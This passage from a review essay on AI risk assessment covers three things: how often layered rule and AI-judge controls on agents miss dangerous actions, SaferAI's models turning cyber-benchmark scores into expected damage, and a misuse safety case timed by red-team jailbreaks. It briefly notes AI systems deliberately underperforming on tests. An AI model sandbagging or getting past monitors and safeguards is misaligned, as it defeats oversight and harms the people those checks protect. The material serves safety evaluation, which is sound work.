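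To call the rules independent of a judge, Yang also required the whole 90 percent interval for the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2. The odds ratio is 1 if a miss by one layer has no effect on the odds of a miss by the other. None of the four pairs met this standard, and for three of them the interval would have been too wide even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. Yang therefore concludes only that the study detected no dependence.

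The evidence that judges tend to miss the same cases is much stronger. For Haiku and Opus, the odds ratio was about 15 overall and about 13 after adjusting for the collection.

### When a control escalates to a person

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other judges returned it for between 2 and 17, and the rules returned it for 3. The miss rates above count a "review" as a catch, because the action did not run. Yang repeated the analysis counting each one as a miss, because the control had not stopped the action by itself. Yang lists five conclusions that reversed.

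| Result | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and each other judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 with one other judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 caught after all three Claude judges missed them | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

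GPT-5.5 is by far the most accurate judge under the first scoring, and its misses overlap least with those of the other judges, but under the second scoring it is an ordinary judge. In the last three rows, the results differ more in degree than in direction, though each time the first scoring favours the judge that escalates most.

The right scoring depends on how often a reviewer stops a dangerous action, and Yang had no data on this. Other studies suggest that reviewers approve many dangerous actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. With a conventional approval prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe actions. An interface that stated the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps reduced this to 24.2 percent. A plain log of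 the same facts reduced it to 32.5 percent, so most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information.

In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a model screened a simulated assistant's actions and escalated all seven that went beyond the user's request for human approval. That is a perfect score if only escalations count, but the 44 people who received the requests approved 46.1 percent of them. Some approvals were reasonable, because the seven actions included harmless extras such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

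Habit may make real reviewers less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts from its coding agent. This is weak evidence about how carefully users review dangerous actions, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands and the company was explaining why it had made automated review the default.

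If reviewers approved 55 percent of GPT-5.5's 47 escalations, about 26 of those actions would go ahead and its miss rate would be about 6 percent. If they approved 24.2 percent, the miss rate would be about 3.5 percent. Both estimates assume that reviewers do as well on these actions as on those in the study by Hossain and colleagues. They could do worse if actions that are hard for an AI judge are also hard for people.

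### What a new layer adds

A developer adding another control might pick the one with the lowest miss rate. To test this approach, Yang took each group of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an added layer caught. The table adds up the results for the four groups, so one action can count more than once. Escalations count as misses.

| Added layer | Missed alone | Extra catches |
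|---|---|---|
| Default rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Default rules plus a set of cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| List of 50 text patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the judges missed dangerous actions at nearly the same rate, but the rules added about four times as many catches. For example, of the 32 dangerous actions that all three Claude judges failed to stop, the rules caught 28 and GPT-5.5 caught 13. If escalations count as catches, the rules caught 31 and GPT-5.5 caught 21.

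The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught no dangerous actions that any group of judges had missed. In the third collection, all four judges had already caught every dangerous action that the new rules caught. Another set of rules might do better, but this result shows that a control can improve on its own test without making the whole system safer.

Yang had offered a reason for this in June in a second report, *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026). Some threats contain recognisable text, but others depend on the purpose of the action. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may read a stored password with the same command, so a text pattern that blocks the thief also blocks the engineer. The cloud rules raised the rule layer's accuracy on the third collection from 48 to 56 percent, but its accuracy on databases and software packages did not change. AI judges scored about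 84 to 85 percent on the whole collection.

Yang concludes that no number of rules can overcome this limit. That may be true of rules that match text, but a single rule set is not enough to prove it. The conclusion does not apply to rules that use other information, such as where the data came from.

Adding a layer also adds false alarms. The rules raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions from the second and third collections. Each of the four main judges raised at most one of the same false alarms, so combining the rules with a judge would add at least 16 to the judge's own.

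### Difficulty or a shared weakness

The number of dangerous actions that Haiku and Opus both missed was about 23 higher than it would have been if their misses were independent. This may be because some actions are hard for any control to recognise, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because the two judges share a weakness.

Yang tried to separate these explanations by scoring each action's difficulty by how many other layers missed it. When the score was based on the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54 percent of the excess joint misses among pairs of judges. When Yang added the rules to the scoring, the share fell to 32 percent. With escalations counted as misses, the shares were 62 and 48 percent, respectively.

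Neither way of scoring difficulty is enough to answer the question. If all chat models share a blind spot, the other judges will miss the same actions, and a score based on their misses will count the blind spot as difficulty. The rules probably don't share the blind spot, but the actions they miss are weak evidence of which actions are hard for a judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and measured each pair's difficulty by how much 100 people had disagreed about it. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent if they had erred independently. Difficulty explained only 7 percent of that gap, but this may understate its role, because the pairs people disagree about are not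 necessarily the ones models find hard.

Yang also checked whether disguised commands tend to fool two judges at once. These commands did so less often than other dangerous actions of similar difficulty, although this result is based on very few cases in which both judges missed the action.

### Other actions, other versions and no attacker

The rules looked less independent when Yang tested them and three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code from RedCode-Exec, a public benchmark from another team. The rules missed 77 percent and the judges between 60 and 73 percent, counting escalations as misses. On a scale from 0 at the lower limit to 1 at independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main study. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so a judge was still more independent of the rules than of another judge, but by a much smaller margin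 than in the main study.

The miss rates also depend on the exact model. In the main study, Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised 76 false alarms. Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had sent to Opus 5, usually without notice. The difference in overlap between the two kinds of pair persisted when Yang held the model versions constant.

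The most important limit for misuse is that nobody tried to get past the controls. Yang used a fixed set of actions written as test cases, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the miss rates of jailbreak safeguards depended heavily on the adversary. A count near 2 therefore doesn't show that the controls would stop someone who deliberately looks for actions that both miss.

The controls also judged each action without its history. Sending a file to an approved auditor looks harmless, but it breaks the user's instructions if the agent built the file from data the user wanted to keep private. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, and blocking the actions it flagged reduced one agent's rate of unsafe outcomes from 43.3 to 5.0 percent.

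## Nine cyberattack models that turn benchmark scores into risk

Whether stopping 90 percent of violations is enough depends on how many people attack and how much damage each successful attack does. In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI and its collaborators tried to estimate that damage for AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each of which converts an AI system's scores on two hacking benchmarks into an expected economic loss per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and the choices behind it.

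### Four factors and a baseline

Every risk model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

For example, if 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and cause $200,000 of damage with each success, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI attracts 50 more groups and doubles every group's chance of success, the expected damage rises to $60 million.

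The team started with 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They looked for realistic combinations that were common in the historical record and in which they expected AI to make a difference. The nine they chose range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

For each scenario, the team first estimated all the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. They used incident reports, case studies and industry statistics, mostly from before criminals had widely adopted AI, and an expert reviewed each risk model. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team gave one of them 12 probabilities, after deliberately falsifying three and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested, and the test cannot reveal errors that the team and the reviewer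 would both make.

### Broad stages instead of detailed attack trees

The team considered drawing an attack tree for a typical network in each scenario but decided against it for three reasons. Networks differ, so AI might help a lot against one and very little against another. Success rates for individual steps in a particular kind of network are also hard to find. A detailed tree needs more estimates than experts can realistically supply, especially if each estimate depends on the outcomes of earlier steps, and fitting so many numbers to so little evidence produces false patterns.

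Murray and colleagues instead used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access to a network or moving from one machine to another. For each scenario, they kept only the tactics whose failure would defeat the attack. They split a tactic into techniques only where this seemed essential, for example because AI would help with some techniques more than others. The result is still an attack tree, but a shallow one, with a single AND gate above at most 14 stages and a few smaller gates below.

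The right level of detail is disputed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that narrow steps are easier to estimate, correspond better to individual benchmarks and show which step is holding attackers back. But an expert who estimates how often state hackers get into a network can draw on every kind of break-in they know about, while a list of specific routes will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different routes when they estimate narrow steps, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could happen.

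Broad stages can also make probabilities harder to estimate. Attackers may move between machines several times in one attack, and the second move is often easier because they can reuse the method that worked the first time. The experts had to account for all of this in one probability, which the team concedes was difficult and may have made the estimates worse. Each expert judged the dependence between repeated steps privately, so nobody else can check that reasoning.

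Each stage must also either succeed or fail. An attacker who gets in but leaves traces counts as having succeeded at that stage, although the traces may make a later stage more likely to fail.

### Benchmarks as a measure of what AI can do

The two benchmarks have 40 tasks each. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and the time the fastest human team needed to solve a puzzle serves as a measure of its difficulty. In BountyBench, the AI has to detect, exploit or repair real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks and an expert check part of the ranking.

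They then picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to suppose that it was the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve, and to estimate each factor for attackers using that system. These answers connect a benchmark score to a probability of success, a number of attackers or an amount of damage.

The connection is weakest for skills that neither benchmark tests. For example, phishing depends on deceiving people, so an expert estimating AI's effect on it has to guess how persuasive a system is from how well it solves hacking puzzles.

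### Multiplying the stages

If B is the benchmark score and s₁ to sₙ are the stages of an attack, Murray and colleagues calculate

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B).

The exact rule would condition each stage's probability of success on all the earlier stages. The paper argues that conditioning on the previous stage is enough because the attack fails if any stage fails, but that reason is not sufficient by itself.

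In the earlier example of an attack with five steps, attempted by equal numbers of experts (90 percent success at each step) and novices (10 percent), the true success rate was about 30 percent and plain multiplication gave 3 percent. If everyone attempts every step, conditioning each step on the one before it gives

0.5 × 0.82⁴ = 0.23.

This is much better, but still too low. Someone who has completed the first four steps is almost certainly an expert, but knowing only that they completed the fourth is weaker evidence of expertise.

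The shortcut is exact if an attacker must complete all the earlier stages to complete a later one, because success at the previous stage then implies success at the rest. It is also exact if, once the result of the previous stage is known, the earlier stages give no further information about the next one. Many break-ins come close to the first condition, since an attacker cannot copy files from a network without first getting into it. However, the team says that the stages in the formula need not be in the order in which they happen. The estimates are probably sounder than the argument for them, because an expert who hears that the previous stage succeeded will usually picture an attacker who has also completed the earlier ones.

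The benchmark score accounts for some of the remaining dependence. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be weak or strong. Each of an attack's two stages succeeds 20 percent of the time with a weak system and 80 percent with a strong one. Both stages succeed 4 percent of the time with the weak system and 64 percent with the strong one, which averages 34 percent. Multiplying the average success rates of the two stages, 50 percent each, gives only 25 percent. Anyone who knows the score can calculate the two cases separately and get the right answer for each.

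Each scenario also specifies a class of attacker and a type of target, which removes some of the variation that would otherwise make success at one stage correlate with success at another. Some of that variation remains. For example, a company that is slow to patch its software may also be slow to notice intruders, so an attacker who gets past one defence has probably found an easy target.

### Alternatives and omissions

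The team uses an OR node when an attacker can try two techniques and either is enough for a stage to succeed, and it treats the two as independent. If each technique works against half of all targets, the estimated chance of success is 75 percent, but the true figure is 50 percent if both work against the same half. Assuming independence therefore tends to make estimates of attackers' success too high at OR nodes and too low at AND nodes. A third kind of node, CHOICE, covers cases in which trying one technique rules out the others.

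Analysts often add a small "leak" probability to an OR node for routes nobody has thought of, much as Schneier added an "unknown attack" to his trees. Murray and colleagues set this probability to zero for simplicity. They also explain how a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, could be a separate node that influences several stages, and they mention statistical tools called copulas for cases where nobody can identify the cause. They did not use the more advanced of these methods in the cyber models.

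### Sampling one expert at a time

For every estimate, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The team fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers. They then used Monte Carlo sampling, which draws values from these distributions many times, to show how uncertain the estimated damage was.

Each repetition takes all its values from one expert, which preserves the link between that expert's estimates for different steps. The 2006 bioterrorism assessment lost this link because it drew every value independently.

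Sampling this way does not capture errors shared across one expert's estimates. An expert who is unsure how much AI helps hackers is unsure about every stage for the same reason, but the computer draws that expert's values for each stage separately.

### Nine people and five simulated experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The scenario had ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, so an expert had to provide up to 50 sets of estimates. The experts did this twice, and between rounds they had a discussion led by people with strong forecasting records.

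The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. They disagreed less about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

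For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates as each of five imaginary specialists, based on written descriptions, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. To test this method, they also had Claude estimate the ransomware scenario that the human experts had estimated. Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 percent away.

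Claude's estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower than people's. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so if all three quantities were 70 percent too low, the expected damage would be too low by a factor of 37. The people's and Claude's estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Claude also sometimes estimated that attackers would gain less from an AI system that could solve harder tasks than from one that could solve only easier ones. This makes little sense, because according to the instructions, the more capable system could solve all the easier tasks too. The five imaginary specialists agreed with one another more than the nine people did, but they were all the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

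### Higher risk in seven scenarios

Murray and colleagues calculated the risk for two levels of AI capability. The first represented the best scores in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Cybench with 55 percent and OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model led BountyBench with 12.5 percent. The second represented a system that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

| Scenario | Class of attacker | Risk at October 2025 level, compared with no AI |
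|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 (amateurs) | Higher |
| Data breach | 2 | Higher |
| Theft and sale of login details | 2 | Higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small company | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 (most capable states) | Lower |

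Phishing had the largest increase, although the benchmarks are least relevant to it. Across the nine scenarios, neither the weakest nor the strongest attackers consistently gained more from AI.

The two decreases are probably an artefact of the method. Claude reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but it also tended to give much narrower ranges than the baseline did. This matters because the team calculated the mean of a quantity as

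mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline estimate of a ransom has a best guess of $2 million and a range of $1 million to $21 million, which gives a mean of $5 million. If Claude's estimate with AI has a best guess of $3 million and a range of $2 million to $4 million, the mean is $3 million. The expected damage falls by 40 percent even though the best guess rises by half. In the scenario of ransomware against large companies, AI raised the attackers' chance of success but the total risk fell, which the team attributes partly to Claude's estimates of the ransom.

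The team used a logarithmic scale to work out how much each of the four factors contributed to the increases. In the example of the criminal groups, where AI tripled the damage, the extra groups account for 37 percent of the change and the higher chance of success for 63 percent. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Claude's explanations included the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure as limits on how often criminals could attack.

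Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI would help attackers move on to larger targets. There was no clear sign of this for ransomware. More attackers seemed likely to turn to large infrastructure sites, but mainly at the higher level of capability.

The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and the October 2025 results are now out of date. The best Cybench score the team cites rose from 12.5 percent in May 2024 to 55 percent in October 2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. The results for a system that solves every task are therefore probably a better guide to current risk, and estimated damage was even higher for such a system. But the risk models give the same estimate for a system that only just solves every task and one that is much better, so assessing further progress would require harder benchmarks and a new round of estimates.

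### Attackers with full access

All nine risk models assume that attackers can use the AI's full capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified a model that anyone can download. The results therefore describe what happens after safeguards fail and don't measure how often they fail.

Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability of getting full access as another factor, but they left it out because jailbreaks still worked on leading models. If it were measured separately, it would not be independent of the probability of completing the attack, because people who can get past a safeguard are probably more skilled than average and so more likely to succeed. Safety cases that combine safeguard tests with capability uplift have the same problem.

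The benchmark scores are a source of error shared by all nine models. If testers don't bring out everything an AI system can do, or if the system deliberately underperforms, its score will be too low. Murray and colleagues point out that every model would then underestimate the danger. The nine low estimates would look like independent evidence, even though they all came from the same error in the scores.

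### The 2026 workshop and the cost of modelling dependence

Twenty-two specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed these problems at a workshop. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on the discussion and their own later analysis in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Several of the people who built the SaferAI models co-wrote the paper, so its criticisms are partly self-criticism.

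They find that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. Abilities tend to improve together, so a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

Modelling these relationships requires many extra estimates. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, and if their correlations varied with the level of AI capability, each expert would need to estimate 225 correlations in addition to the original 50 values. Experts find correlations hard to judge, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these estimates could cancel out the benefit of including them. They conclude that risk models should have few parameters.

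This partly supports SaferAI's choice of broad stages. Conditioning each stage on the previous one and on a benchmark score is an easy way to include some of the dependence. It improves on plain multiplication, as the example of the experts and novices shows, but nobody knows how much dependence it leaves out.

Workshop participants were also sceptical of detailed risk models when data are scarce, because a complicated calculation can look precise while depending on guesses. But they noted that considering only a few scenarios leaves out the damage from all the others. Many current methods may therefore give only a lower limit on total risk, which is good enough for comparing two defences but a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe.

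### Attackers and defenders who react

The nine risk models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' use of AI because they expected attackers to adopt it faster. If defenders catch up, the estimates will be too high.

The number of attackers should also rise when attacks become more likely to succeed, but the risk models do not link the two. Suppose it is equally likely that 100 groups attack once each with a 5 percent chance of success or that 300 groups attack once each with a 15 percent chance. The expected number of successes is 25, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average chance of success ignores the link and gives 20.

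Criminals may also switch between types of attack. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but it increasingly just steals them. Nine separate risk models cannot show whether a defence has stopped attackers or only made them switch to another type of attack. This was also the main objection to the 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

Jackson and colleagues describe ways to include these reactions, such as adding time steps, rules for how defenders respond, or simulated attackers and defenders that interact. All of them require more parameters. The alternative is to keep the risk models simple and update them often, but workshop participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

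They favoured building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results, as climate scientists do. Two models might disagree about the total damage but agree on which of three defences would prevent the most. This agreement is reassuring only if the models do not share the same mistakes. Nine models that all use the same benchmarks and the same AI system to produce estimates could share mistakes, as can programs written by people with the same gaps in their knowledge of geometry.

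### Checking the predictions

A model of the risk that AI adds to cyberattacks is hard to test against past attacks, because there are few records of severe attacks that criminals could not have carried out without AI. Some parts of the model are easier to test. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's estimates with the results of controlled trials in which novices attempt a task with and without AI.

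One of Murray and colleagues' ransomware models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that combine encryption with theft, enough for security companies to notice. If this doesn't happen, something in the model is wrong, but an increase would not prove it right, because attacks could increase for other reasons and both AI and crime are changing quickly. Testing an attack from start to finish, where possible, checks the probability of success more directly, but not the number of attackers or the damage.

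### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which preceded the workshop paper and shares some of its authors, proposes a different use of probabilities. AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but these often rely on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The earlier paper proposes replacing them with an estimated probability that the risk has become intolerable, calculated with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities influence others.

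SaferAI's risk models are technically Bayesian networks too, but they follow the stages of particular attacks. Jackson and colleagues instead start with a threshold and work back to the conditions that would lead someone to cross it. Their example is phishing, where the conditions include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well attackers can tailor them to victims, how much of the work attackers can automate and how well defences detect the results.

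A full network also lets analysts reason backwards. In the example of the AI system that is equally likely to be weak or strong, suppose the first stage of an attack succeeds. The chance that the system is strong rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the second stage's chance of success rises from 50 to 68 percent. SaferAI's simplified networks do not allow this for any two stages, because the team collected only the numbers needed to calculate the whole attack's chance of success.

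The drawback is again the number of estimates required. A node that depends on five others, each with four possible states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they have difficulty representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues prefer them to fault trees partly because fault trees are static, but their own proposal would also need regular changes to both its structure and its numbers.

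The available evidence would also be hard to convert into probabilities. In one cited study, 54 percent of people clicked on links in phishing messages that AI had researched and sent automatically. Messages from human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages achieved 12 percent. AI therefore gives a large advantage to someone who would otherwise send ordinary messages, but mainly saves experts time. The number of recorded phishing attacks reportedly grew about fourfold between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. That period began before chatbots were widely available, so the total does not show how much of the increase AI caused.

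A network could at least show these uncertainties. It would not determine how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society rather than statistics.

### Estimates in bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that precise probabilities are appropriate for new and rare events. An engineer can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its transformers and circuit breakers, but a modern AI system has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, each of which may span a factor of ten, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice.

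According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested calculation for likelihood is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse).

This has the right form, because each probability is conditional on the step before and the steps can only happen in that order. But bands do not make the conditional probabilities easier to find. If the people able to misuse the system are unusually skilled, an assessor who uses the rate of harm from all attempted misuse will make the same mistake with bands as with exact numbers.

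Bands also widen when an assessor multiplies them. If each of the three probabilities lies between 1 and 10 percent, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range may accurately reflect what anyone knows about a catastrophe that has never happened. But a safeguard that halved the risk would often leave it in the same band, so an assessment that uses bands could miss an improvement that SaferAI's method is designed to measure.

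Wisakanto and colleagues put more effort into finding risks than into refining the numbers. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, specialised knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, then trace how these could combine to cause harm. This could reveal attacks that SaferAI's selection would miss, since SaferAI favoured types of attack that were already common. Murray and colleagues object that this method may produce more scenarios than anyone can analyse. They justify their own choice by arguing that entirely new kinds of attack will probably make up a small share of the risk over the next 12 months, but that argument becomes harder to defend as AI systems improve.

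## A misuse safety case that combines safeguard tests with capability uplift

SaferAI's cyber models leave out the effect of an AI system's safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes including it by measuring how much time an attacker loses to the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues include staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim was to connect tests of safeguards to decisions about releasing a model. The example describes what a hypothetical developer could do, and they did not apply it to a real system.

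### An argument divided into claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot help anyone cause serious harm. If tests show that it can, the developer has to base the argument on the safeguards instead.

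The example's main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not add more than a chosen amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year. To make this testable, Clymer and colleagues consider only one pathway to large-scale harm and one class of attacker, novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They then divide the main claim into smaller ones.

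| Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along this pathway | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert assessment |
| Testers are better than novices on average, with similar resources and good incentives | Rules for hiring and pay |
| The assistant behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that it is not hiding its behaviour |
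| The estimate of time lost to account bans is cautious | A separate test and expert judgment |
| The calculation of harm is cautious | Expert assessment |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's policies |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's policies, and no outsider likely to remove them |

The argument fails if any one of these claims is false, so a fault tree for it would have an OR gate at the top. The assistant might still be safe in that case, but the developer would no longer have shown that it is.

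Clymer and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the eight claims. If errors in the claims were independent, a developer who was 95 percent sure of each claim would be only about 66 percent sure that all eight were true. The errors are probably correlated, because so many of the claims rely on expert judgment. Correlation would raise the 66 percent, but one misjudgment could then undermine several claims at once.

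### How testers' time becomes a cost curve

To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the pathway. The team building the safeguards does not see these requests, so it cannot tune the safeguards to them. The developer then pays a red team to get answers despite the assistant's refusal training and the classifiers on its inputs and outputs.

Testers can word a request however they like, combine parts of several answers and start with the easiest requests. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. The developer then combines these curves and extends the trend beyond the hours the testers worked.

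The shape of the curve matters as well as the time to the first success. If a tester spends days finding one jailbreak that works on every request, the curve stays flat and then rises almost vertically. If each request needs its own jailbreak, the curve rises slowly. The first success might take equally long on both systems, but the second would give far more protection against someone who needs dozens of answers.

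The safety case depends on the testers trying hard. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them bonuses for success, drop those who do much worse than the rest, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. Testers would not know the correct answers, but they could submit an attempt for grading every five minutes without penalty. Real attackers get no such feedback, so the test should underestimate how long they need to evade the safeguards.

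AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long it took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in two real systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes for one system, using a publicly known weakness. The other took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

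*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak for four leading models and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak that would cost less than an estimated $14,000. Novices in the safety case can have almost $30,000, so this result alone does not show that they couldn't afford a jailbreak.

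### Account bans and daily patches

The hypothetical developer also bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. During the main test, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores, because actual bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. A separate red team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks that stop a banned user from opening a new account. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

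Adding times is safer than multiplying probabilities, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts are not independent. But averages are not enough here, because much of the risk may come from the few people who are quick at both finding jailbreaks and replacing accounts. Testing each skill with a separate red team doesn't show whether the same people are good at both.

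Measuring time also leaves out deterrence. The developer in the example reports the worst cases to the authorities, and fear of arrest may stop someone who has plenty of time. This omission makes the risk look higher than it is.

The test needs a separate adjustment for patching. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains the assistant and the classifiers to resist newly discovered jailbreaks, but a tester who found a universal jailbreak could fulfil the whole set of requests before the next patch. According to the experts in the example, a novice in the middle of a real project would not benefit from more than three answers a day, so the test triggers a patch after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give several testers variations of each one to get a steadier measure of how well patching works.

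### From time to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model to calculate how much harm the extra time prevents. The model compares a world without the assistant to one with it, using these quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts |
| T | Time a person invests in an attempt, with probability density f_T(t) | Experts |
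| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded assistant | Calculation |
| Q | Harmful requests a person makes per unit of time when there are no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| r | Number of requests so far | |
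| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to fulfil r requests | Tests of the safeguards |

The expected harm per year without the assistant is

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt.

The integral averages the chance of success over all the amounts of time people might invest, with more weight on the common ones. Putting p_post in place of p_none gives R_post, the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant. The uplift is the difference:

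U = R_post − R_none.

The 23 May 2025 version of the paper has p_pre instead of p_none in the formula for R_none. This is almost certainly a misprint, since R_none is the risk with no assistant. As printed, the formula would make U zero or negative for every assistant, however weak its safeguards, because p_post is never higher than p_pre.

To get p_post, Clymer and colleagues shift the curve for the assistant without safeguards:

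p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Without safeguards, a person who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same person needs extra time E(r) to get the same answers, and then has the same chance of success. In this model, safeguards reduce harm only because some people stop before spending the extra time.

For example, at three requests a day, a two-week attempt involves 42 requests. If evading the safeguards took seven hours in total, about as long as AISI's expert needed for the better-defended system, the person would reach the same chance of success only seven hours later, which would hardly deter anyone. If patching forced the person to spend seven hours on a new jailbreak every day, evasion would take 98 hours. Fast patching can therefore matter more than how long the original safeguards take to evade. AISI also expects novices to need far longer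 than its experts.

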